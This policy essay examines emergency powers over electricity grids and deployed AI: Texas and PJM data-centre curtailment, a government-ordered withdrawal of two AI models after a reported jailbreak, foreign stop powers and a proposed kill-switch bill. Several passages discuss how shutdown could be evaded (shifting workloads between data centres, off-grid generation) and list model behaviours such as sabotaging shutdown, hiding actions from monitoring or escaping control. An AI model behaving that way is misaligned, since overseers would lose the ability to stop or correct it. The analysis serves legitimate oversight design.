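CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, sued ERCOT over the prices and over its plan to make other companies cover unpaid bills. In *CPS Energy v. ERCOT* (2023), the Texas Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that ERCOT has sovereign immunity. The majority held that ERCOT, though a private non-profit company, acts as an arm of the state because it performs a public function under the commission's complete authority. The dissenting justices argued that a private corporation shouldn't have the state's immunity.

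The best argument for immunity is that an operator who feared being sued might have hesitated to disconnect users on the night of the storm, when there were only minutes to spare. Without immunity, judges would also have to reconstruct such a decision years later, with information nobody in the control room had at the time.

But this argument doesn't fit the pricing decision. ERCOT's managers had a day and a half to decide when to end the $9,000 price, and they could have asked the commission what its order required. The argument also doesn't fit the claim by Panda Power, a plant developer, which the court decided alongside CPS Energy's. Panda alleged that misleading forecasts from ERCOT had persuaded it to build power stations that the market didn't need. Forecasting demand takes months, and a fear of being sued for carelessness might even improve the forecasts.

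Some leaders faced consequences despite the immunity. ERCOT dismissed its chief executive within weeks, several of its directors resigned, and all three utility commissioners left office. But these departures compensated no one, and public anger tends to fall on whoever is in charge at the time, whether or not they made the mistake. The court also found that complaints like CPS Energy's belong before the commission, which is awkward because the commission itself had ordered the prices in dispute.

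Several other American grid operators already take a middle course, with FERC-approved tariffs that protect them from claims over ordinary negligence but not over gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. A law could also give full protection for urgent orders to disconnect and less for decisions the operator had time to review. Either approach would have let control room staff act freely on 15 February while keeping managers answerable for their decisions on the 18th.

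### How the safeguards performed

Narrow legal grounds did little to restrain the Department of Energy until a court enforced them. The catch-all "other causes" in section 202(c) made it easy to include a long-term concern. The court's ruling now sets a narrower test, 91 years after Congress wrote the statute. A new AI law could limit emergency powers from the start to dangers that require immediate action and that no other authority can deal with in time.

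Expiry dates were a weaker restraint than they might appear. The department had to publish a new finding every 90 days, which the public could examine. But the same official could issue each order, and every renewal gave opponents a new order to contest. Michigan repeated its objections in filings such as the Attorney General's *Request for Intervention, Rehearing, and Stay*, which challenged the fourth order. The court's eventual decision covered less than a sixth of the time the plant had spent under orders by the end of the year. A limit on the total duration of the orders, or a requirement that someone else approve the second renewal, would have been harder to get around.

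The Texas price had the opposite problem because it had no clear end date. The commission's reasoning implied that the $9,000 price should end with the forced outages, but ERCOT still had to decide to end it. If the price had lapsed automatically when the last user was due to be reconnected, ERCOT would have needed a reason to extend it and a new decision to do so.

Publishing the reasons for emergency orders helped outsiders check them. The department had to explain why it thought there was an emergency, and the court cancelled the first order because that explanation was inadequate. In Texas, the market monitor compared the commission's stated reason with what ERCOT had done and found within two weeks that the two didn't match. A secret order, or one that cites only "national security", would be much harder for outsiders to check.

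Inquiries were good at preventing further mistakes but couldn't reverse those already made. FERC and NERC published their full report on the Texas outages nine months after the storm, and regulators adopted many of its recommendations on cold weather and load shedding. The market monitor worked much faster, but it could only recommend a correction to the commission that had issued the pricing orders.

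The grid operators' independence from the plant owners helped. MISO owns no power stations, so its opinion that Campbell could close safely was taken seriously in the dispute. ERCOT didn't profit from the $9,000 price either, so an honest mistake is a more plausible explanation than self-dealing. However, its board did include representatives of companies in the market until the legislature removed them in 2021. A committee appointed by the state's political leaders now chooses the directors. This reduces the industry's influence but increases that of politicians, and the Campbell orders show that independence from owners doesn't protect an operator from a minister who wants a particular outcome.

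Only court review led to a finding that the department had broken the law, and it was slow at every stage. The department answered objections to its first order 18 days after that order expired, and it answered objections to the second order nine weeks after that one expired. The court heard the case almost ten months after Michigan filed it, then took another four months to rule. Jones Day reported that all the other challenges to the recent orders were on hold until the Michigan case was decided.

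A late ruling can influence who pays, and it sets limits for future orders, but it can't undo months of unwanted operation. An emergency order to pause an AI model might last only days, so a court would have to start reviewing it almost at once, and a judge would have to be able to suspend the order while the case continued. Otherwise the company and its customers would go through the whole pause before learning whether it was lawful.

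## Data centres as users that can be cut back

Grid operators can already cut power to some of the data centres that run AI models. Texas wrote this authority into law in 2025, and PJM, the largest US grid operator, wants to cut back power to new data centres before it interrupts any existing customer. These rules treat a data centre as a very large electricity user, like a smelter. An operator doesn't need to know what the computers are doing, and usually can't find out.

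### Texas Senate Bill 6

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, in force since June 2025, requires the state's utility commission to set connection standards for new or expanded sites that would draw more than 75 megawatts, about as much as 19,000 Texas homes use at peak hours. The commission can lower that threshold. A steelworks has the same duties as a data centre of the same size, because the act does not mention AI or data centres.

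Utilities must also plan how to cut back high-voltage customers during forced outages if those customers connect after 31 December 2025. They must install any necessary equipment before the customer connects. This duty has no 75-megawatt threshold, but critical industrial sites and critical gas facilities are exempt. The gas exemption should help prevent a repeat of 2021, when utilities cut power to equipment that supplied gas to power plants. Utilities also ran short of circuits to rotate outages between that year, and large sites that they could disconnect separately would have helped. Ten data centres of 500 megawatts each could have provided a quarter of the 20,000 megawatts that Texas had to cut.

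ERCOT can act earlier when a site above the threshold has backup generators able to serve at least half its demand. Once ERCOT has used all its market services except those that respond to frequency, it can tell the utility to make the site run on its own generators or cut its demand. The act doesn't exempt the generators from pollution limits.

ERCOT must also create a paid service in which sites of at least 75 megawatts compete to offer reductions before an expected emergency. The sites get at least 24 hours' notice and must then stay curtailed until the alert ends or they can safely return. Users who already cut back when prices are high can't take part, so ERCOT avoids paying for reductions it would get anyway.

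On 18 September 2026 the commission adopted the main connection standards. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March and gave developers more time to start drawing power. Few new sites can use the standards yet, because in August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect, and ERCOT postponed the next stage of its connection study. According to Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, ERCOT hoped to finish the audit by December.

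### A data centre beside a wind farm

Senate Bill 6 also lets the commission set conditions when a new data centre shares a grid connection with an existing power plant. Without such conditions, the data centre might use power that the rest of the grid was relying on. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes one such project, a 260-megawatt AI data centre planned with Google in Armstrong County, next to the 265.5-megawatt Goodnight wind farm.

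The commission approved it on 24 July 2026, on condition that in an emergency the data centre disconnect completely within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT. The owner gets no payment for this and can't join any of ERCOT's paid schemes. ERCOT must give an hour's warning "when practicable".

The developers objected that a neighbouring data centre on the same connection already had to shed 265.5 megawatts, as much as the wind farm could produce. The new site would raise the total to 525.5 megawatts. The commission answered that if only one of the data centres shut down, the other would use the wind farm's output and the grid would gain nothing.

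The developers also warned that a shutdown within 30 minutes could damage servers and destroy data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk that the developers had accepted in exchange for a faster connection. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) suggests that the order could become a template for other large sites. The approach would be harder to copy for AI models, because a government has no equally valuable permission to offer a company already selling its model.

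### PJM's plan to cut new data centres first

PJM runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It has now failed in two consecutive auctions to buy enough generating capacity to meet its reliability standard, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. It also expects summer peak demand to grow by nearly 66,000 megawatts over ten years, with data centres a major cause.

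In July 2026 PJM's board proposed a compulsory registry of new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts. PJM's members had preferred a voluntary registry, but the board thought this wouldn't do enough to cover the shortfall. E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* reports that, from June 2027, PJM could cut power to large new users that lack their own generation, and would compensate them.

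PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* places these cuts at alert level 1. PJM would first use its available power plants and call on users who cut back in response to prices. It would then cut power to the new data centres, and only afterwards to existing customers, including factories it already pays to accept cuts. An affidavit quoted by Power Magazine describes the data centre cuts as a step "prior to impacting existing customers".

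PJM reasons that new users shouldn't make the power supply less reliable for existing ones. But a user's connection date is a poor guide to the harm an interruption would do. A new data centre might be serving a hospital, while an old factory could easily stop for an afternoon. More operators will soon have to make this choice. FERC has found most grid operators' rules for connecting large users inadequate and told them to write new ones, Utility Dive reports.

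### Moving data centres onto backup power

The backup-generator orders that the Department of Energy has issued under section 202(c) since January 2026 also apply to data centres. The January order, as quoted in a PJM notice, let PJM direct backup generators at data centres and other large sites to run "as a last resort" before or during a level 3 alert.

During a heat wave in May, PJM asked for a more forceful version that would let the companies that own the wires disconnect data centres from the grid, so that the sites would switch to their generators automatically. PJM could take this step only after using nearly all its other tools, but before cutting off ordinary users. *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the department granted the request. In late June, PJM (2026) applied for another order to cover the first three days of July.

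The emergency manual from PJM (2026), which took effect on 23 July, makes backup generation a regular step in PJM's emergency procedure. Each use still needs a section 202(c) order, so if PJM expects to need one, it has to notify the department early, around the time of a level 1 alert. The July operations summary from PJM (2026) lists two warnings that PJM might have to use backup generators.

A data centre that switches smoothly to backup power keeps serving its customers, so curtailment orders can free hundreds of megawatts for the grid without slowing any AI model.

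### Data centres that disconnect themselves

Operators also worry about data centres that leave the grid without being told to. Even a brief dip in voltage can damage servers, so many sites have equipment that moves them to backup power within milliseconds. Some sites draw more than 1,000 megawatts, and losing that much demand at once disturbs the grid in much the same way as losing a large power plant, except that frequency rises instead of falling.

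Losing 2,600 megawatts of data centres at once could bring down the whole West Texas grid, according to an executive at ON.energy, which sells backup power designed to prevent this problem (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). The formula for falling frequency also gives the rate at which frequency rises when load is lost. On the example grid used earlier, frequency would start to rise at 60 × 2,600 / (2 × 4 × 60,000), or about 0.33 hertz per second. Voltage near the data centres would rise too.

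In July 2026 Texas regulators approved rules that require new data centres to stay connected through temporary disturbances. A site that fails to do so could be ordered to disconnect. The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency miners, puts the cost of complying at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. Data centre companies also dispute ERCOT's authority to impose such rules on electricity users.

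NERC has the same concern about the rest of the continent. On 4 May 2026 it issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), a Level 3 alert, the most serious kind. It is only the third Level 3 alert in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) cites drops and swings in large users' consumption that happen within seconds, too fast for operators to respond.

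The alert sets out seven actions for grid companies, on matters such as how they model data centres and what they check before connecting one. Recipients had to answer 33 questions by 3 August. But the actions are not mandatory, and NERC can't fine a company for ignoring them, as Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains.

Binding duties on data centres would have to come through registration. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) proposes to register large computing sites and make them subject to reliability standards. These standards currently reach such sites mostly through their utilities. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), a site would have to register if it connects at 60 kilovolts or more, can draw at least 20 megawatts and has at least 1 megawatt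 of computing. A factory with a large server room might qualify. The duty to register would fall on whoever uses the power for computing or hosts those who do, so the registered company could be a landlord that runs no AI itself.

### What a power cut does to AI work

Training can be interrupted fairly easily because companies regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the state of its training, so that they can resume after a failure. If a run uses 20,000 chips and saves every 30 minutes, a sudden power cut would destroy 15 minutes of work on average, or 5,000 chip-hours. With a few minutes' warning, the company could save first and lose almost no work. But a four-hour cut would still leave 80,000 chip-hours unused, so a company might prefer to pay for batteries or generators.

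Inference is harder to postpone because somebody is usually waiting for the answer. The company can send requests to another data centre if it has spare chips there, or answer more slowly. It can also run the chips at lower power, which normally slows them by a smaller percentage than it cuts their consumption.

National Grid, the British network company, tested this kind of flexibility in December 2025 with the data centre operator Nebius and the software company Emerald AI. They used 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the chips that run AI models, at a site near London. Adshead reports in *National Grid, Nebius and Emerald hail datacentre power throttling* that they sent the site more than 200 simulated grid events over five days. Some imitated the jump in demand at half-time in football matches, and others imitated a long spell with little wind.

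Emerald's software cut electricity consumption by up to 40 per cent while the most important work ran as normal. In one simulated emergency it cut consumption by 30 per cent in 30 seconds, and it sustained some reductions for up to 10 hours. Varun Sivaram, Emerald's chief executive, described three methods: delaying work that can wait (such as fine-tuning a model), moving work to another data centre, and ranking jobs by priority.

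A response in 30 seconds is easily fast enough for ERCOT's 10-minute contracts, though not for a sudden drop in frequency. The bigger doubt is whether the result would hold at scale, since the 96 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, would have drawn around 135 kilowatts, less than a five-hundredth of the Texas threshold. The partners also chose the tests themselves. A commercial site running at full capacity for customers who need quick results would have less work it could delay.

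*Power Access for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes connecting data centres sooner if they commit to a mandatory plan for reducing the power they draw from the grid. They could do this with software, batteries or generators, and the grid operator would check the reductions through live measurements. The author, Arushi Sharma Frank, also advises Emerald AI, so she has an interest in the idea, but factories have accepted similar terms for decades.

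### Electricity as a safety lever

Some writers on AI safety suggest using the electricity supply to slow or stop dangerous AI systems. A large AI data centre is hard to hide and impossible to move quickly. It depends on substations and transmission lines, and its utility knows where it is and how much power it uses. The utility can also cut the power by opening a breaker, without the AI company's cooperation. This ability would matter most if the company refused an order or had lost control of its software.

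Existing grid powers are a poor legal basis for ordering a model to be stopped because of what it might do. Since the Campbell ruling, section 202(c) has required a danger of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply, and a dangerous model can run on a grid that has enough power. The compulsory cuts in Senate Bill 6 also depend on a grid emergency. Texas regulators' staff defended the rules on staying connected by stressing how limited they were, and one of them, Floyd Walker, quoted by Webb, compared the rules to those on home wiring, which affect homeowners without regulating them. It would be difficult to say the same of an order to stop a model.

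Section 215A comes closer. If AI agents were attacking the grid's control systems, the President could identify a grid security emergency, and the Secretary of Energy might then be able to order power cuts at the data centre running the agents. An attack on banks would not qualify unless it also endangered the grid.

A legislature could create a new power to shut data centres, as a British proposal would do. But many data centres host hundreds of unrelated customers, so disconnecting one to stop a single model could also take down a payroll system or a hospital's records. A partial cut would be less disruptive, but the company would decide which work to stop. The software in the London trial was designed to protect the most important jobs, and an AI company's most important job may be the model that the government wants to slow.

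Companies can also move AI work between data centres. Adshead quotes Sivaram on shifting it between two Oracle sites with a delay of only 10 milliseconds. Anthropic offers Claude through three cloud companies, so stopping it would mean cutting power at many sites in several countries. If utilities cut power to all of them at once, they could cause the sudden loss of demand that NERC is trying to prevent. To protect the grid, they would have to stagger the cuts, which would leave time to move the model elsewhere.

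On-site generation is probably the most serious weakness, and current policy encourages it. Texas lets data centres with enough backup capacity run their generators instead of cutting back, and PJM would exempt new users that bring their own supply from its early cuts. The wider Armstrong County site will include 933 megawatts of gas turbines with no grid connection, more than three times the capacity of the wind farm. White & Case suggest that the 30-minute shutdown rule could push developers towards fully off-grid sites. A government could try to stop fuel deliveries, but it would need another legal power to do so, and a site with full diesel tanks could keep running in the meantime.

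Using grid powers against AI models would give companies one more reason to leave, and grid operators would lose some of the large, flexible users they most want to be able to cut back. So power cuts make sense only as a last resort, when the danger is grave enough to justify shutting down whole sites.

The electricity system may be more useful to AI regulators as a source of information. Utilities could ask applicants whether a new site will run the most advanced AI models, much as Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining. Meter readings could help confirm that a site had obeyed an order to shut down, as long as inspectors could also check its generators. The readings wouldn't show whether a company had paused one particular model, because the same chips might be drawing just as much power to run or train another.

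## What governments can order today about deployed AI

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone that night. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July.

Nobody had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The Commerce Department normally uses these controls to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. The United States has no law designed for stopping a running AI model, and only a few other countries have one.

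### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

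On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud partners. At least five other companies had called officials by the next morning. The government then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. an official gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" but wouldn't describe the threat.

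The formal order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could switch to an older one.

Commerce gave no details of its security concern in the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could help someone make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying. He said the order came from the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that another part of the department did such assessments.

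Anthropic replied that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases of leading models. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it.

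Anthropic later tested its claim. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government hasn't published anything that contradicts it. Officials might still have worried that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a broader one, and they couldn't have ruled that out in a day. That is an argument for a short precautionary order, but not for one without an end date.

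### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own products worldwide the next day, and the cloud companies were to follow as soon as they could.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When it blocks a request, the user is notified and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards before and after the change and considered both sets extremely strong. The settlement still inconveniences users slightly, because the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

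At the same time, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to let officials test the safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide computing power for government testing, and help write a common industry standard. Some of this continued earlier work, and Anthropic didn't present the promises as conditions for lifting the order, so an outsider can't tell which ones the government insisted on. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

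### What a grid order would have included

The Department of Energy had to publish its reasons for keeping the Campbell coal plant open, so a court could review them. Commerce issued its order in an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs an export licence. Commerce doesn't publish these letters, and the public could read this one only because Bloomberg obtained it and printed it on 16 June.

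Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, which is a good reason to keep some details secret, but Anthropic's engineers needed those details to fix the problem. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act addresses this conflict by having the government share classified information with affected companies where practicable. Anthropic, by contrast, was still inferring on the day of the order which report had prompted it.

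The order also went straight to a full ban for the people it covered. Grid operators normally try milder steps first, and they give instructions in megawatts, which a plant or utility can measure and control. Commerce divided users by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check. The company could easily have distinguished between customers or models and, less reliably, between kinds of request. Because export law focuses on foreigners, officials chose a distinction that was unworkable in practice, and the partial ban became a total one.

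The eventual solution was much narrower, restricting one kind of behaviour and leaving the rest of the model running. Anthropic needed about two weeks to build and test it, so nobody could have ordered it for that Friday night. As a stopgap, the company might have made its existing classifiers stricter or sent every cybersecurity request to the older model. The government had asked for voluntary action first, but according to Sacks, Anthropic's only options were a quick fix or full withdrawal.

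Commerce did not say publicly when the order would end or what steps would get it lifted. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* urged the department to explain the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other companies should expect similar treatment. The controls lasted 18 days, whereas a section 215A order would have needed renewing after 15.

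Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter needs no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government on 23 June. Anthropic recovered its models by negotiating, and Fable 5 was available again eight days after Legion sued.

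### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce's legal authority for the order was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the published letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order covered foreign nationals from every country, including allies, and Commerce identified no military-intelligence use. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

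A more basic difficulty is that the model never leaves the data centre. When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, they get an answer but don't see the weights or source code. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the Commerce bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't enough to count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

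One plausible reply from the government is that access might gradually give away the technology, because a foreign company could ask a model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train its own, a process known as distillation. The analogy with ordinary software weakens this argument. A programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version a computer runs, but the rules still don't treat sharing that version with a foreign national as a release.

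The other reply is that some answers may be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. This reply would support blocking those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop them, which the two sides disputed.

The order worked anyway, because Anthropic obeyed it within hours while disputing its merits. A government can therefore get a model switched off, at least for a few weeks, even when its legal power to do so is doubtful, if the company would rather negotiate than defy it. This makes the limits in any purpose-built law more important, because a court may rule too late, as with the Campbell plant.

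### Voluntary rules in the United States

Ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security. It tells officials to design a voluntary framework with AI companies, under which the companies could give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. One section states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The order gives security tasks to five senior officials but puts none of them in charge, and none has the power to halt a model.

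The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's procedure, and after June they have good reason to believe it. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest when the government asked, although their agreements were voluntary. The framework may therefore work much like a licensing system, but without the published criteria or appeals that a licensing law would normally include.

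On 29 September, the President and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends several layers of internal controls and outside audits but has no provision for halting a system.

California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents, but neither law gives authorities the power to interrupt a model. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and any versions of it they controlled, but Governor Gavin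 Newsom vetoed the bill.

### Stopping powers in other countries

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contained a binding requirement about stopping. Perez counted both powers for officials to order a halt and duties for companies to carry one out or make one possible. Six come from the EU, China, South Korea and Vietnam. The seventh is a Californian law that requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content.

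The table shows the main powers that public authorities hold under the other six.

| Law | Who may order | On what ground | What the order can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The Commission judges it necessary and appropriate | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model |
| EU AI Act, Articles 79 and 82 | National market regulators | A high-risk system breaks the rules, or follows them and is still dangerous | Correct the system, withdraw it or recall it |
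| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Activate an emergency shutdown |
| South Korea, AI Framework Act, Article 40 | Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation finds a breach of safety duties | End or correct the breach |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | Responsible state agencies | A serious incident | Suspend, recall or reassess the system |
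| China, 2023 rules on generative AI, Article 21 | Relevant regulators | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | Suspend the service |
| China, 2026 rules on human-like AI services, Article 30 | Relevant regulators | The provider refuses to make corrections | Stop the service |

Article 93 is the only one of these provisions aimed at the general-purpose models, such as Claude, on which other companies build their products. The Commission's demand is binding, although the Act calls it a "request". A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 suits a regulator that has decided a model shouldn't be on the market. It doesn't create an emergency procedure with steps and deadlines, and Perez regards it as only a partial precedent for one.

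The EU Act also requires high-risk systems, such as some that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to have a "stop" button or something similar. The company using the system must assign people who can operate the button, but no public authority has the right to press it or order someone else to. If the company has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must suspend its own use and tell the supplier and the regulator. This doesn't stop the system anywhere else, just as a factory that switches off its own electricity can't make the grid operator do anything about the power plant.

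South Korea's older law comes closest to a grid emergency power. An agency head can act to prevent imminent harm without first proving that a company broke a rule, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the law doesn't make one agency responsible, so in a crisis several might act, or none might. The science minister can also recommend, but not require, that companies build an emergency shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a function it never built. The newer AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, deals with the function only by funding research on how to build it.

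Vietnam's law is the most detailed about who should do what. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. Under a separate provision, the authorities can ask for systems that were already running when the law took effect in March 2026 to be stopped if they find a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

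The Chinese laws mostly restrict what AI services may produce, but the 2026 rules also require providers to prepare for emergencies. These rules took effect on 15 July and cover services that imitate human conversation and companionship. Each provider must have an emergency response plan. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop the service, and keep the relevant records. These duties resemble a utility's obligation to plan its load shedding in advance. However, each AI company plans only for its own service, while Texas utilities shed fixed shares of a cut that ERCOT sets for the whole grid.

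By Perez's count, only the laws of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam provide for stopping a system while it is running. The others act on a service, a licence or a product's availability. None of the forty instruments specifies who may approve a restart or on what evidence, and no law in force covers the servers, chips or power supply that a model runs on. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't fill these gaps, because they concentrate on delaying development or release rather than on models already in use. In June, Anthropic and the government had to improvise a restart procedure because no law provided one.

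### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Lieu's bill, H.R. 9917, would create the first American power to stop an AI model in operation. It would add a section to the Homeland Security Act. The Secretary of Homeland Security would use the powers through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

The bill sets two thresholds, $100 million of computing power and $500 million of revenue. Revenue is measured over the previous calendar year, so a company whose first big model became popular this year would not be covered until next year, however dangerous the model was. The Secretary could close that gap when updating the definitions of covered models and companies, which the bill requires the department to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. In each update, the department must consider the burden on small businesses, the model's capabilities and how the developer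 makes the weights available. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

Within the same 90 days, the department would have to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop inference on its model;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
- shut the model down.

In Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the sponsors describe the bill as requiring companies to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut [their AI systems] down". However, throttling is only one of the graduated measures, along with moving users to a fallback model, that the department must consider when it writes the rules but need not adopt. The department must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. If it left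 the graduated measures out, the law would require companies to prepare for the harshest steps but not for the mildest one. Most companies can already throttle their models, but an official in a hurry might well prefer a power that the law spells out.

Companies would have to report a "covered incident" to the department within 15 days of learning about it. The term includes a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or escaping control. It also includes a model's unintended conduct if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Incidents during structured testing don't count.

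Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence on that determination, but doesn't need their agreement. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and may include any of the four compulsory measures. That wording probably allows others, such as throttling. On the facts published so far, the bill wouldn't have supported the June order, because a jailbreak that harms nobody isn't a covered incident.

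A company that receives an order must carry it out and confirm that it has. It must also preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of how the model has been running. Preserving the weights prevents the company from shutting the model down in a way that makes it impossible to restore or investigate. The company must also notify operators and users as far as practicable. The department must check compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or the telemetry.

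The Secretary must explain the order in a report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require the department to publish its reasons. Information that companies submit is exempt from freedom of information laws. The bill would still improve on the June letter, since Congress would receive the reasons without relying on a leak.

### Appeals and penalties

The bill gives a company 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the request is denied if the Secretary doesn't respond. If an order came at noon on a Monday and the company used its full 48 hours, the department would have until noon the following Monday to reply, and the model could be off for that whole week.

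The company can also go to the D.C. Circuit, the court that decided the Campbell case, within 60 days of the order. The House text doesn't require it to ask the Secretary first, so it could presumably file the same day. But the bill sets no deadline for the court and has no provision for suspending an order during the case. Michigan waited almost ten months for its hearing in the same court. The bill would give Legion and other customers no right of appeal, even if an order closed their businesses.

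A company that defied an emergency order, or failed to preserve the weights or notify its users, could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The limit for other violations is $2 million. The $20 million maximum is about 13 times the highest daily penalty for breaking a North American grid reliability standard. After 25 days, penalties at that rate would total $500 million, the annual revenue at which the bill starts to apply. The largest AI companies might still be able to afford that. The department would also have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing a penalty. In an urgent case, the Attorney General could instead ask a court to intervene, even before the company had broken the law.

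The bill excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it, which could weaken the whole scheme. That is sensible for a late form or a faulty log. Read literally, though, it would also excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency, as long as the company repaired it within those 30 days. The bill doesn't require anyone to test the mechanism beforehand.

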